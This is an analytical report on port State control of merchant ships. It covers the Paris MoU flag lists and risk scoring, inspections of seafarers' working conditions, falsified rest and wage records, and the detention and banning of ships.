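A ship with five points or more is high risk. To be low risk, a ship must pass all of a separate set of tests, also listed by the Danish Maritime Authority. Its flag must be on the white list and have been audited by the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. Its company and its recognised organisation must both have a high performance rating. The ship itself must have had at least one inspection in the past 36 months, no detention in that time and no more than five faults at any inspection. All other ships are standard risk.

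The class determines how long a ship can go between inspections, as the Paris MoU's *Selection scheme* sets out.

| Class | Officers may inspect after | Officers must inspect after |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 5 months | 6 months |
| Standard risk | 10 months | 12 months |
| Low risk | 24 months | 36 months |

A 15-year-old bulk carrier under the flag of the Comoros, which is on the worst part of the black list, has two points for type, one for age and two for flag. Those five points make it high risk regardless of its own record. Under Malta's flag the same ship would have three points and be standard risk, so its owner would face half as many inspections. A good flag therefore has commercial value, though the flag supplies at most two of the five points that make a ship high risk. A newer container ship under the Comoros flag is high risk only if its company has a poor rating and either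 its recognised organisation or its own detention record adds another point.

The company score is the part of the profile best suited to dealing with hidden ownership. It rates the firm responsible for a ship's safety management, which for a ship like the *Ever Given* would normally be the German manager, and it covers every ship that firm runs under any flag. The score is based on the firm's faults and detentions per inspection relative to the regional average, with a failure of a ship's safety management system counting as five ordinary faults. A detention in Genoa can therefore lead to an earlier inspection in Gdansk for another ship the firm runs, and changing a ship's flag does not clear the manager's record.

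Officers must inspect a ship regardless of the interval if it has had a collision or grounding on its way to port, may have discharged pollutants illegally, has lost its classification for safety reasons, or does not appear in the database. These are "overriding factors" under the rules. The rules also list "unexpected factors", which allow an early inspection but leave the decision to the authority. A complaint from a seafarer or a union about conditions on board is an unexpected factor. The authority must assess the complaint but need not send an officer. If it does not inspect, the ship normally stays eligible for inspection at its next port in the region, so the crew may still get an inspection there.

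### The white, grey and black lists

The flag points come from a table that the Paris MoU recalculates each year. It covers the previous three calendar years and every flag with at least 30 inspections in that time. The method starts from an accepted detention rate, which the members have set at 7 per cent, and asks whether a flag's record is too far from that rate to be plausible as chance. Two limits answer the question:

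Black limit = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))

White limit = Np − 0.5 − z√(Np(1 − p))

N is the number of inspections and p is the accepted detention rate, so Np is the number of detentions a flag would have if it matched that rate exactly. The square root is the standard deviation, the usual size of chance variation around that number. With z set at 1.645, a flag whose true rate is 7 per cent has roughly a 5 per cent chance of landing above the black limit through bad luck. The 0.5 corrects for detentions being whole numbers. A flag above the black limit goes on the black list, a flag below the white limit goes on the white list, and the rest are grey.

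Officers inspected Palauan ships 517 times. At a detention rate of 7 per cent, 36.2 of those inspections would have ended in detention. The standard deviation is 5.8, and multiplying it by z gives 9.5. Adding this and the formula's 0.5 correction to 36.2 gives a black limit of 46.2. Officers detained Palauan ships 60 times, which is above the limit, so Palau is on the black list. The same calculation reproduces the limits that the Paris MoU publishes for other flags.

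To rank flags, the Paris MoU calculates an "excess factor". It raises the accepted rate in steps of three percentage points and recalculates the black limit each time, until the limit exceeds the flag's number of detentions. The steps for the Comoros, which had 59 detentions in 254 inspections, are as follows.

| Accepted rate | Black limit for 254 inspections | Excess factor at that limit |
|---|---|---|
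| 7% | 24.97 | 1 |
| 10% | 33.77 | 2 |
| 13% | 42.34 | 3 |
| 16% | 50.75 | 4 |
| 19% | 59.04 | 5 |

The 59 detentions are 8.25 above the fourth limit and just under the last, which is 8.29 above the fourth. This gives an excess factor of 4.99, matching the published figure. Even if the accepted detention rate were 16 per cent, the Comoros would still be well over the limit. Flags with an excess factor between 1 and 2 are medium risk, those between 2 and 3 medium to high, those between 3 and 4 high, and those above 4 very high.

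The current lists took effect on 1 July 2026, and the Paris MoU will use them until 6 July 2027. They put 40 flags on the white list, 19 on the grey and 10 on the black. Maritime Cyprus' *Paris MOU 2024 performance lists for Flag states and Recognized Organizations (ROs)* (2025) reports that the previous year's lists covered the same number of flags, with 40 on the white list and 17 on the grey, which leaves 12 on the black.

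The formula compares flags with the 7 per cent that the members chose, not with the actual average, which was about 4 per cent over the three years. A large flag can therefore be worse than average and still be white, as Panama is, even though the annual report's explanatory note describes a white flag as significantly better than average.

### How far open registries differ

The table shows the results for nine open registries from 2023 to 2025.

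| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahamas | 1,604 | 40 | 2.5% | White |
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
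| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

Officers detained Cameroonian ships in almost one in three inspections, more than eleven times Malta's rate. Cameroon's sample is small, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap, since a rough 95 per cent range for its rate is 24 to 40 per cent. Malta's rate matches that of Greece, a traditional maritime country, and is slightly above Britain's 2.7 per cent.

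Flags of convenience therefore differ in the condition of their ships. An open register can have a record as good as an ordinary national register's, or one of the worst in the world. Malta and Cameroon have in common the loose tie between owner and flag that the ITF objects to.

The figures are a weaker measure of how well each registry supervises its ships, because registries attract different ships. An old general cargo ship that Malta would turn away has to register elsewhere. Some of Cameroon's rate probably reflects ships that other registries refused, although Cameroon's registry chose to accept them.

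Most detentions involved ships under white-listed flags, which accounted for 72 per cent of the total because they have most of the ships. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together accounted for 39 per cent of all detentions. Ships under black-listed flags accounted for about 5 per cent of inspections and 20 per cent of detentions. An authority that looked only for black-listed flags would miss most substandard ships, which is a good reason for the profile to include the company and the ship's own record.

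### What the lists measure badly

Every detention counts the same in the flag lists, whatever caused it, so a flag whose ships have defective fire doors can have the same rate as a flag whose crews go unpaid. Breaches of the Maritime Labour Convention made up about 21 per cent of the faults officers recorded in 2025, so the lists mostly reflect safety and pollution. An owner who neglects the lifeboats may well neglect the cabins too, in which case a general list would still be a fair guide to labour conditions. A researcher could test this by building a separate list for labour faults from the inspection results that the Paris MoU publishes in bulk.

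The points for ship type suit labour enforcement less well. General cargo ships had a detention rate of 6.8 per cent in 2025 and accounted for 41 per cent of all detentions, yet they get no points for type. Oil tankers, with a rate of 2.7 per cent, and gas carriers, with 1.4 per cent, get two points each. The points presumably reflect how much harm an accident would do. That makes sense for preventing oil spills, but unpaid wages or a lack of clean water harm a crew just as much whatever the ship carries.

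A flag with few inspections needs a lower detention rate to get onto the white list, because a small sample leaves more doubt about its true rate. The white limit for a flag with 100 inspections is 2.3 detentions, or 2.3 per cent. For Panama, with 5,731 inspections, it is 369, or 6.4 per cent. India had one detention in 45 inspections and is on the grey list, while Panama is on the white list with a rate more than twice as high. For the same reason, a flag with few inspections can have a higher rate and still stay off the black list. Tunisia is grey with five detentions in 31 inspections, a rate of 16 per cent, while Saint Kitts and Nevis is black with a rate of 11 per cent over 372 inspections.

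The formula rates a flag grey when the evidence is thin, which is statistically reasonable. The rating still affects owners, because a ship under a grey flag cannot be low risk. The same is true of a ship under a flag with fewer than 30 inspections, such as Kuwait, which had 26 inspections and no detentions.

The calculation will change on 6 July 2027, together with the EU's directive on port State control. The Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation* describes the new method for recognised organisations (ROs) and calls it consistent with the one for flags. A detention rate below the overall average will earn a high rating, a rate from the average up to but not including twice the average will earn a medium rating, and anything higher will earn a low rating. Small samples will have separate criteria.

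If the same thresholds apply to flags, Malta, the Bahamas and the Marshall Islands would be rated high on their 2023 to 2025 results, Liberia and Panama medium, and all ten black-listed flags low, ignoring any adjustment for small samples. Low-risk status now requires a white-listed flag. If it required a high rating instead, ships registered in Liberia and Panama, two of the three largest registries, would lose the three-year interval between inspections. The Paris MoU (2026) has announced that the revision will also add environmental factors to the risk profile, but its announcement does not mention a separate score for labour.

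Targeting also distorts the detention rates, because the lists count inspections rather than ships, and officers inspect the worst ships most often. For example, a flag might have 100 ships that trade only in Europe. Twenty are bad, officers inspect them every six months, and 30 per cent of those inspections end in detention. The other 80 are good, officers inspect them once every three years, and 1 per cent of those inspections end in detention. After three years the flag has 200 inspections and about 37 detentions, a rate of 18.4 per cent, well over its black-list limit of 20 detentions. If officers had chosen ships at random for the 200 inspections, they would have made about 14 detentions, a rate of 6.8 per cent, and the flag would be on the grey list.

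The effect partly corrects itself. Once the flag loses its white status, its good ships can no longer be classed as low risk, so officers inspect them about once a year and mostly find nothing wrong. Over the next three years, that would bring the flag's rate down to 10.7 per cent, which is still high enough for the black list. This distortion is too small to produce the gap between Malta and Cameroon, but it could easily push a flag across a limit it was already near.

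Some random inspections would give an unbiased rate to compare with the official one and make inspections harder to predict. The Paris MoU offers a public risk calculator, and an owner who finds that a ship is low risk knows it will probably face no routine inspection for two years. The present rules leave little room for random checks. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency tells owners that its inspectors will not generally select a ship unless it is due for inspection or one of the listed factors applies.

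### The same flags in Asia and the Pacific

Authorities in Asia and the Pacific cooperate under the Tokyo MoU. Its published limits fit the same formulas and accepted rate of 7 per cent, and its lists use the labels high, medium and low performance. The table compares the Paris results for 2023 to 2025 with the Tokyo results for 2022 to 2024, from the Tokyo MoU's *Flag Performance List*.

| Flag | Detention rate, Paris MoU | Paris list | Detention rate, Tokyo MoU | Tokyo list |
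|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | 31.9% | Black | 26.9% | Low |
| Tanzania | 28.8% | Black | 26.7% | Low |
| Comoros | 23.2% | Black | 14.0% | Low |
| Vanuatu | 14.2% | Black | 9.1% | Medium |
| Belize | 13.5% | Black | 10.0% | Low |
| Sierra Leone | 5.8% | Grey | 13.4% | Low |

Cameroon and Tanzania do badly in both regions, which makes it less likely that their European results are due to how ships were targeted for inspection or to a few bad ships. Sierra Leone's results differ sharply between the regions. Its Tokyo figure is more reliable because it rests on 1,183 inspections, compared with 172 in the Paris region, but the ships under its flag may also differ between the two. A flag's rate covers only the part of its fleet that trades in that region, so a registry can have a good record in Europe while most of its substandard ships sail elsewhere.

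Regions also differ in how they use the results. The Abuja MoU's *Ship Risk Profile*, used in West and Central Africa, is similar but treats a ship as high risk at four points. The Paris MoU wants the regional agreements to make more use of each other's data, but its flag lists still count only inspections by its own members. Under the Paris system, a 15-year-old bulk carrier from Sierra Leone with no other risk points has three points and can go a year between inspections. If the Paris MoU used the Tokyo MoU's results for Sierra Leone's flag, the ship would have five points and a compulsory inspection every six months.

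## Inspecting working and living conditions on board

An officer who boards a ship to check labour conditions usually also has to inspect its lifeboats, fire pumps, charts and pollution equipment, which leaves little time for each. The Paris MoU's 2026 instruction on the Convention sets out the labour part of the visit. In the initial inspection, the officer mainly checks the ship's documents. In a more detailed inspection, the officer compares them with actual conditions and may question the crew. Port States must accept a valid certificate as evidence that the ship complies, so the Convention requires a reason for a more detailed inspection.

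### The documents

The Paris MoU expects officers to examine at least these documents.

| Document | Who issues it | What it should show |
|---|---|---|
| Maritime labour certificate | The flag State or a recognised organisation | An inspector found that the ship met the flag State's rules |
| Declaration, Part I | The flag State, or a recognised organisation if authorised | The national rules that apply the Convention, with any exemptions and "substantially equivalent" measures |
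| Declaration, Part II | The shipowner, with certification by the flag State or a recognised organisation | How the owner keeps to those rules between inspections |
| Employment agreements | The shipowner and each seafarer | Wages, leave and other terms |
| Medical certificates | A doctor | Each seafarer's fitness for work at sea |
| Table of working arrangements | The ship | The planned schedule for each position |
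| Records of work or rest | The ship | The hours each seafarer actually worked or rested |
| Two certificates of financial security | An insurer or other provider | Money to get an abandoned crew home, and to compensate for death or long-term disability |

The officer can use the two parts of the declaration together. For example, Part I might state that the flag State requires ten hours of rest a day, and Part II that the master reviews the rest records every month and reports breaches to the company. The officer can then ask for last month's report.

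A full certificate lasts up to five years, with an intermediate inspection between the second and third anniversaries. A ship can therefore go up to three years without anyone inspecting its labour conditions for the flag State.

The certificate lapses when the ship changes flag or another company takes over as shipowner. The flag State can then issue an interim certificate for up to six months, after an inspection that covers the required subjects only "as far as reasonable and practicable". The ship needs no declaration during that time. The flag State cannot issue a second interim certificate, but an owner who changed flag again could apparently get one from the next registry.

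### Who pays the certifier

Many flag States leave inspections and certificates to recognised organisations, most of which are classification societies that also survey hulls and engines. The owner normally chooses a society from the flag State's approved list and pays its fees. A surveyor who refuses a certificate over filthy cabins or missing wage accounts may lose the society that owner's business, possibly including the more valuable hull surveys.

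The Convention deals with this conflict of interest only in part. A flag State may authorise only organisations that it recognises as competent and independent, and inspectors may have no direct or indirect interest in the operations they inspect. But Part A's four tests for these organisations cover only expertise, keeping it current, knowledge of the law, and adequate size and structure. The advice to check that an organisation is "independent and accountable" appears only in the non-binding Part B, and the Convention has no rule on who pays.

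The flag State remains fully responsible for the certificates and must supervise the recognised organisations that issue them. Port States also give these organisations some reason to be careful, because an organisation's poor rating raises the risk score of the ships it certifies. But this is a weak check on labour conditions, because an organisation with an excellent record on hulls can still accept a false wage account.

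### Grounds for a more detailed inspection

Standard A5.2.1 of the Convention gives four grounds on which an officer may look beyond the certificate and declaration:

- The required documents are missing, incomplete, invalid or false.
- The officer has clear grounds for believing that conditions on board breach the Convention.
- The officer has reasonable grounds to believe that the ship changed flag to avoid the Convention.
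- Somebody has complained about specific conditions on board.

The officer must carry out a more detailed inspection if the suspected fault could be a clear hazard to the crew's safety, health or security, or if there is reason to suspect a serious breach of the Convention. In other cases the Convention leaves the choice to the officer, although the Paris MoU instructs officers to inspect in more detail whenever they have clear grounds. A rest record with identical hours for every day of the month, including nights when the ship entered port, would be a good reason to inspect further.

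An avoidance motive is harder to establish. The Paris MoU gives its officers no test for it, so they would have to infer it from events. Suppose a port detains a ship over unpaid wages, and a month later the ship returns with a new flag, an interim certificate and the same unpaid crew. If the new flag State has not ratified the Convention, suspecting avoidance adds little, because the Paris MoU already requires a more detailed inspection whenever its officers inspect a ship from a non-ratifying State. The suspicion matters more if the new flag State has ratified, since the interim certificate might otherwise have ended the inspection.

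Ships under 500 gross tons must meet the Convention's standards but do not have to carry a certificate or declaration, although an owner can ask for them. The officer instead looks for a report showing that the flag State has inspected the ship, which it must do at least every three years. If there is no report, the officer should make a more detailed inspection. If something looks wrong, the master should have a chance to explain it or show that the flag State accepted an equivalent measure. The officer can contact the flag State if in doubt. The Paris MoU acknowledges that the Convention's requirements can be very general, so inspections of small ships depend heavily on the officer's judgement.

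### The 16 areas and private interviews

A more detailed inspection that starts from defective papers, visible conditions or a suspicious change of flag covers, in principle, the same 16 areas that the flag State had to check before it issued the certificate:

- **The crew:** minimum age, medical certificates, qualifications, crew numbers, and the use of licensed or regulated recruitment agencies.
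- **Their employment:** employment agreements, payment of wages, hours of work or rest, and the on-board complaint procedure.
- **Life on board:** accommodation, recreational facilities, and food and catering.
- **Health and protection:** accident prevention, medical care on board, financial security for repatriation, and financial security for the owner's liability.

An inspection that starts from a complaint is generally limited to the subject of the complaint. If a cook reports rotten meat, the officer examines the food stores and the galley. If the officer then finds crew members sleeping in a flooded cabin, that discovery provides clear grounds for inspecting the rest of the working and living conditions on board.

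Complaints can also cover subjects outside the 16 areas, such as a seafarer's right to go home and the maximum time a seafarer may serve on board. A ship can pass a routine inspection of all 16 areas while one of its crew is months overdue for repatriation, so the officer may find out only if that seafarer, or someone acting for them, complains.

Some standards depend on the ship's age or the person's status on board. The Convention's rules on cabin construction apply only to ships built after it took effect for the flag State, and older ships remain under ILO conventions from 1949 and 1970 where those already applied. The ILO's experts regard cadets as seafarers, but some flag States treat them as trainees with fewer rights. Paris MoU officers should apply the whole Convention to a cadet if they have clear evidence that the cadet does ship's work beyond the training programme, regardless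 of the job title in the cadet's papers.

Private interviews help officers check the documents against the crew's own accounts. The Paris MoU only suggests that an officer consider them, but it gives advice on protecting the people who talk. The officer should pick several names from the crew list in front of the master, so that the choice looks impartial, and include people who did not meet the officer during the tour of the ship. The interviews should take place one at a time in a closed room and last about equally long, because a much longer interview could show the master who had talked. The officer should also avoid interrupting anyone's rest.

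These precautions can't always keep an interview confidential on a small ship. If the officer asks about a deduction from one seafarer's wages, the master can guess who mentioned it.

### How a complaint proceeds

Under the Convention, a seafarer can make an "onshore complaint" to the authorities in any port of a ratifying State where the ship calls. Handling one can involve up to four steps under the Convention and the Paris MoU's instruction.

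1. **Preliminary inquiry.** The officer checks whether the complaint concerns the Convention and whether there is anything to support it. A manifestly unfounded complaint ends here. Otherwise the officer decides whether to record it in THETIS, the shared inspection database, and carries out a more detailed inspection if the ship is still available.
2. **Resolution on board.** The officer asks whether the seafarer has used the ship's own complaint procedure, which normally starts with the head of department and goes up to the master and then the owner. A seafarer who has not should try it first, unless there is a good reason not to. Part B accepts fear of reprisal, undue delay and an inadequate procedure as good reasons. The officer then tries to help the parties settle the matter, and must hear the master and the shipowner.
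3. **Referral to the flag State.** If they do not settle it, the officer notifies the flag State and sets a deadline for advice and a plan to correct the problem. If the flag State undertakes to resolve it and to provide a plan in time, the officer has no further part in the case.
4. **Report to the ILO.** If the flag State does not resolve the complaint by the deadline, the port State sends the officer's report and any reply from the flag State to the Director-General of the ILO. It also informs shipowners' and seafarers' organisations in the port State.

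If the officer finds a clear hazard to the crew, or a serious or repeated breach, they must detain the ship. Lesser disputes go through the longer route. At its last step, the ILO can keep a record and alert people who may want to take up the case, but it cannot order an owner to pay. An engine-room hand claiming $300 in disputed overtime could go through all four steps and still have to sue for the money.

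The entry in THETIS puts more practical pressure on the owner because it remains until an officer receives evidence that the complaint is resolved or another member State carries out a satisfactory inspection.

The authorities must keep a complainant's identity confidential, but an officer may ask for the seafarer's name, nationality and job before investigating. This makes it easier to check facts and identify malicious complaints, but a frightened seafarer has to trust an official from a country they may be visiting for a single day.

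### Union inspectors and the fear of complaining

A complaint may also come from a union, a professional body or anyone else with a legitimate interest in the ship's safety. The ITF's inspectors work for unions and have no official power to detain a ship, but a seafarer can speak to one of them, and the ITF can then complain in its own name.

Several Australian cases started this way. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority's (AMSA) *Case Studies* describes an ITF complaint in August 2023 about food, wages and hours on the Liberian-flagged bulk carrier *MSXT Emily*. Inspectors found that the crew had not been paid monthly, that their signatures on employment agreements had been forged, and that they had been pressured to sign new agreements for lower pay. AMSA's director of operations thanked the ITF for reporting the matter in *One-year ban for bulk carrier for appalling treatment of seafarers*.

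The crew had reason to want help, but a seafarer who complains can lose the next job. Many seafarers work on temporary contracts and rely on the same company or recruitment agency to hire them again. In *A Culture of Adjustment* (Baumler, De Klerk and colleagues, 2020), one welfare or advocacy worker said that seafarers without permanent contracts who cause trouble do not get back on board. Flag States must prohibit and penalize retaliation, which the Convention defines as any adverse action over a complaint made in good faith. But a company can retaliate by not offering the seafarer another contract, and the seafarer will struggle to prove the reason.

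Union inspectors can also fail to get on board. In November 2026 the ITF (2026) reported that its inspectors in Australia had been refused access to the *Lavender*, a bulk carrier under the Marshall Islands flag, despite reports of an explosion near a crane and of oil leaking through the engine room. One crew member told a union representative, "There are problems, but I no talk." This is the ITF's account, and the federation was also in dispute with a rival union that it accuses of protecting bad employers. Still, the seafarer's answer illustrates how hard it can be for an inspector to get a witness to talk.

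### How false records get past an inspection

An owner can keep two sets of documents to deceive an officer who relies on paperwork. PortNews reports that the *DL Carnation*, inspected in the Australian port of Gladstone after a complaint through the ITF, had two sets of wage accounts. One showed the pay promised in the crew's contracts, and the other showed what the crew actually received, which was more than $17,000 a month less in total. Ship Technology reports that on another ship AMSA inspected, the crew had duplicate employment agreements with a 25 per cent difference in wages and received the lower wage.

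Seafarers who lose money through false wage accounts have a reason to expose them. False rest records are harder to uncover because the crew often write them. The inspecting officer is then asking them to admit that they signed something untrue, and a truthful answer could delay their ship and anger their employer.

Researchers at the World Maritime University in Sweden have studied this practice, which seafarers call "flogging" the records. For the 2020 study, Baumler and colleagues conducted 71 interviews with 81 people, including seafarers, port officers, shipping companies and accident investigators. They also held two focus groups, one with ITF inspectors and one with port officers. They concluded that false recording was widespread:

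- Seventeen of the 20 seafarers blamed crews that were too small for the work, particularly in port and on ships where two officers alternate six-hour watches.
- Eleven of the 20 thought that adjusting records had become part of shipping's culture. One chief officer had learned it from his seniors and expected his cadet to do the same.
- Forty-two of the participants who were not seafarers, more than 85 per cent of that group, knew that it happened.

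Some of the pressure comes from companies that require accurate records but react badly to them. One officer said that when the records showed a breach, the company's office emailed to ask why, so the crew changed the figures to avoid the emails. A chief engineer said that honest reports had led the company to question the crew's ability to run the ship. Some companies also tie masters' bonuses to records without breaches, and some recording software encourages crews to change entries until the hours comply.

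Port inspections can add to the incentive to falsify records. According to Baumler and colleagues, officers systematically checked only the watch schedule and the records of work or rest, and rarely tested whether the records were accurate. A ship could therefore get into trouble for honestly recording a 16-hour day, but would probably pass if it falsely recorded 12 hours. Officers blamed a lack of time and staff, the number of other things they had to inspect, and the difficulty of finding indisputable grounds to investigate further.

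The study cannot establish what share of rest records is false, because its sample was small and not random. The ITF Seafarers' Trust, a charity linked to the unions, also paid for it. But the seafarers were admitting their own misconduct, and port officers, investigators and some shipowners' representatives agreed that records were false, though a few shipowners' representatives put some of this down to clerical mistakes. That agreement makes it unlikely that the practice is confined to a few ships. The university followed up with *Quantifying an Inconvenient Truth* (Carrera-Arce, Manuel and Bartuseviciene, 2024), a quantitative study of seafarers' experience of the rules.

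Officers can catch some falsification by comparing records that the crew made for different purposes. If a rest record shows the second officer asleep from midnight to six, but the logbook shows the same officer on the bridge when the ship took on a pilot at three, one of the two must be wrong. Participants in the 2020 study disagreed about how far to trust logbooks. A member of the port officers' focus group said that falsifying a logbook feels like a criminal offence, while an accident investigator described logs that listed a lookout who was resting. A port's own records of arrivals, pilots and cargo work should be safer to use, because the crew do not write them.

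Baumler and colleagues recommended that port officers check whether rest records are accurate during every initial inspection. They also wanted the six-hours-on, six-hours-off watch to count as clear grounds for a more detailed inspection, because they considered it incompatible in practice with the rest rules. But that would also burden owners who manage the system honestly.

Even if records were accurate, the standard itself would still be a problem. Helen Sampson, who directs Cardiff University's seafarers' research centre, argues in the university's *Fatigue, anxiety and no access to medical care* that crews can get too little rest even when ships follow the Convention. She points to the *NCL Salten*, which ran aground beside a house in Norway after its second officer fell asleep on watch. The ship had called at three ports in the previous 24 hours.

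### The *Wooyang Venus*

The *Wooyang Venus* is a bulk carrier of 87,000 deadweight tons, built in 2005. It flies the Marshall Islands flag, and a South Korean company manages it. Australia detained it three times in less than three years, each time partly over records of work and rest.

The first detention, in December 2023, followed an ITF complaint about food, rest and bullying. Inspectors confirmed much of it, finding poor food, false records of the crew's hours, a posted schedule that did not match the watches people stood, and evidence that the master had physically assaulted a seafarer. AMSA released the ship after accepting the company's plan to send home a crew member who had asked to leave, set up a catering committee, instruct its fleet on handling complaints, and teach crews to follow the rules on hours and record their hours accurately.

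*Australia Bans Bulk Carrier Over Repeated Falsification of Crew Rest Records* (Schuler, 2026) reports that AMSA detained the ship again in August 2026 because the crew's hours were not being recorded or monitored properly. After another complaint under the Convention, inspectors boarded the ship in Newcastle on 29 October. AMSA (2026) announced that they found someone had deliberately falsified the records to hide excessive hours. The ship left for Korea on 31 October, according to The Maritime Executive's *Australia Bans Bulker After Finding Falsified Crew Work Records* (2026), and AMSA barred it from Australian ports for 90 days. AMSA cited the deliberate falsification, the repeated faults and doubts about the owner's and operator's safety management.

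Complaints led to at least two of the ship's three detentions, and a risk score alone might not have singled it out. If the first two detentions had happened in the Paris region, the ship would have had four points by October 2026: two as a bulk carrier, one for its age and one for the detentions. That is one point short of high risk, unless its manager or recognised organisation also had a poor rating. The next inspection would normally have come ten to twelve months after the last, but officers responding to the complaint returned within about three months of the August detention.

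Australian inspectors were therefore able to detect false records, at least when somebody told them where to look. Correcting the cause was harder. The 2023 plan relied largely on instructions and training, which help a crew that does not understand the rules. They help much less when the crew understands the rules but has too few people to do the work, which is the explanation most seafarers gave Baumler and colleagues. The measures AMSA lists did not include more crew or a lighter schedule. Many of the seafarers trained in 2023 had probably left by 2026, since most contracts last less than a year.

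A more demanding plan could have required the company to compare each month's rest records with port calls and cargo work, send the results to AMSA, and add an officer if the hours still did not fit. This would have cost more and needed someone to follow it up after the ship left Australia. The Convention has no detailed procedure for monitoring such plans. The Paris MoU has tried to fill this gap by asking the flag State or a recognised organisation to validate the owner's plan, and by keeping a notice in THETIS until the owner completes it. A later inspector can then see what the owner promised, but still has to check whether the recorded hours match the hours the crew worked.

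## Detaining ships, barring them and recovering wages

An owner's promise to pay a crew or correct records is easiest to enforce while the ship is in port. After it sails, the officer who found the fault can do little except warn the next port. The Convention therefore lets officers detain a ship over serious faults. Some port States also ban the ship from their ports, which keeps costing the owner money after it leaves.

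### When an officer must detain a ship

Under Standard A5.2.1, an officer must stop a ship from sailing in either of two situations:

- Conditions on board are clearly hazardous to the crew's safety, health or security.
- The fault is a serious or repeated breach of the Convention, including of seafarers' rights.

Convention No. 147 covered only clear hazards. The test for serious or repeated breaches matters most for wages.

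The Paris MoU's instruction on the Convention gives a non-exhaustive list of faults that may justify detention. These are some of them.

| Subject | Fault that may justify detention |
|---|---|
| Age | Anyone under 16 working on board |
| Hours | Repeated breaches of the limits, missing records, or records falsified to hide excessive hours |
| Crew numbers | Too few seafarers |
| Contracts | Repeated lack of valid employment agreements, or clauses that deny seafarers' rights |
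| Pay | Unpaid wages |
| Living conditions | Unhygienic cabins, galleys or toilets, or heating that does not work properly |
| Food and water | Too little, or too poor in quality, for the intended voyage |
| Insurance | No certificate of financial security for repatriation or for the owner's liability |

The officer still has to judge each case. Five days' food may be enough for a ship going from Rotterdam to Hull, but the same stores would justify detention if the ship were leaving for Brazil.

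Wages are harder for inspectors to check than food because companies often pay seafarers by bank transfer from an office ashore, so there may be no proof on board of whether the money arrived. The Paris MoU allows officers who cannot confirm non-payment on board to put the crew in touch with a local union or someone else who can help them bring a claim, or to pass the case to another authority ashore. The ship may therefore sail before anyone has settled a genuine claim.

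### Release, notice and undue delay

The owner can get a ship released by correcting the faults or by proposing a plan with actions and dates. Before accepting a plan, the officer should consider the length of the next voyage, the danger to the crew, the ship's labour record, and whether the owner could correct the faults in the current port. A replacement part for a cold store may take two weeks to reach a small harbour, so a plan makes sense if the next voyage is short and the crew has other food. Unpaid wages seldom need a plan, because an owner with money can transfer it in a day or two.

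This worked well for the crew of the bulk carrier *MSXT Emily*, who complained through the ITF in 2023. AMSA reports that the seafarers were paid in full, about A$76,890, before it released the ship. They did not have to sue in a foreign court or wait for the flag State to act. AMSA then barred the ship for a year and notified both its flag State, Liberia, and its next destination, Japan.

Under the Paris MoU's rules, a port State that detains a ship over labour conditions must inform the flag State and the shipowners' and seafarers' organisations in its own country. It may also inform the ILO and the next port. The port State can use the standard letter to invite a flag State representative on board and to set a deadline for a reply.

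Some flag States impose their own requirements after a detention. The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Port State Control Detentions* (2026) requires the company to analyse the root cause within 30 days, although the Authority may soften its follow-up if it considers the detention unjustified. Each detention counts against the flag's record, so a registry has a commercial reason to investigate.

The Convention also protects owners. Standard A5.2.1 requires port States to make all possible efforts to avoid detaining or delaying a ship unduly, and to pay compensation if they fail. The owner must prove both the error and the loss. According to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's notice on *The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2025* (2025), British rules set the same burden of proof, and the agency charges the owner for an inspection that ends in detention and for any return visit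 to check repairs.

Owners can appeal, but under the revised EU directive on port State control an appeal should not suspend the detention, according to a European Parliament summary. This stops owners from using weak appeals to free a ship, but it also means that an owner with a good case has to wait in port and claim compensation afterwards. Officers might reasonably be more cautious about detaining a ship over a disputed wage account than over a broken lifeboat, since it is easier to make a mistake about wages.

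### Bans in the Paris region

A ship that owners can get released each time may come back in the same condition. The Paris MoU deals with this through "refusal of access", which closes every port in the region to the ship. Its page *Refusal of Access (banning)* gives three grounds:

- Officers detain the ship for the third time within 36 months if its flag is on the black list, or within 24 months if its flag is on the grey list.
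- The ship leaves port in defiance of a detention.
- The ship leaves for an agreed repair yard and does not go there.

The European Union's *Directive 2009/16/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) requires the port authority, at a ship's third detention, to tell the master in writing that a ban will apply as soon as the ship has left. The British notice sets out how bans for repeated detentions get longer.

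| Ban | When it can end |
|---|---|
| First | After 3 months |
| Second | After 12 months |
| Third | After 24 months, if the ship has a white-listed flag, a recognised organisation that a member State accepts and a company with a high rating |
| After a further detention | Never |

No ban ends automatically. To have one lifted, the owner must request and pay for an expanded inspection, the most thorough kind. The ban stays in force if the ship changes flag or owner, so a company cannot escape it by selling the ship to another company controlled by the same people. A banned ship may still enter a port in an emergency, to prevent pollution, or for repairs, under conditions that the port State sets.

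Romania detained the *AMIR 1*, which flew Tanzania's flag, in Constanța on 25 February 2026 and let it leave on 27 April for a repair yard in Yalova, Türkiye. The ship never called there, according to the Paris MoU's *M/V "AMIR 1"* (2026), so the region banned it from its ports on 14 May. Under the British rules, a ban of this kind has no set length and lasts until the owner satisfies the authority that detained the ship that the ship meets all the conventions' requirements.

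Bans are rare, with only 19 in the region in 2025 (Paris MoU, 2026). One reason may be that the rule on repeated detentions applies only to black-listed and grey-listed flags. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands are on the white list. The *Wooyang Venus*, the Marshall Islands ship that Australia detained three times in under three years, would not have received a first ban in Europe for those detentions, but it would have if it had flown Cameroon's flag.

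Under the rule, a good flag still counts as evidence about the ship after three detentions, which are much better evidence. A white-listed registry has more to lose and may deal with the owner itself, but the rule does not require it to. The European Union's *Directive 2024/3099* (2024), which member States must put into national law by 6 July 2027, will lengthen some bans for multiple detentions by 12 months.

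### Australia's wage cases in 2026

Australia bars ships of any flag after a single detention. Carey (2017), in *The Maritime Labour Convention, 2006*, traces this strictness to *Ships of Shame*, a 1992 parliamentary inquiry that followed the loss of six bulk carriers off Western Australia. The inquiry found crews without enough food, officers who beat seafarers, and ships that kept one pay book for inspectors and another recording the lower wages the crew received. Carey interviewed people in the Australian industry and concluded that the Convention works well when port States enforce it.

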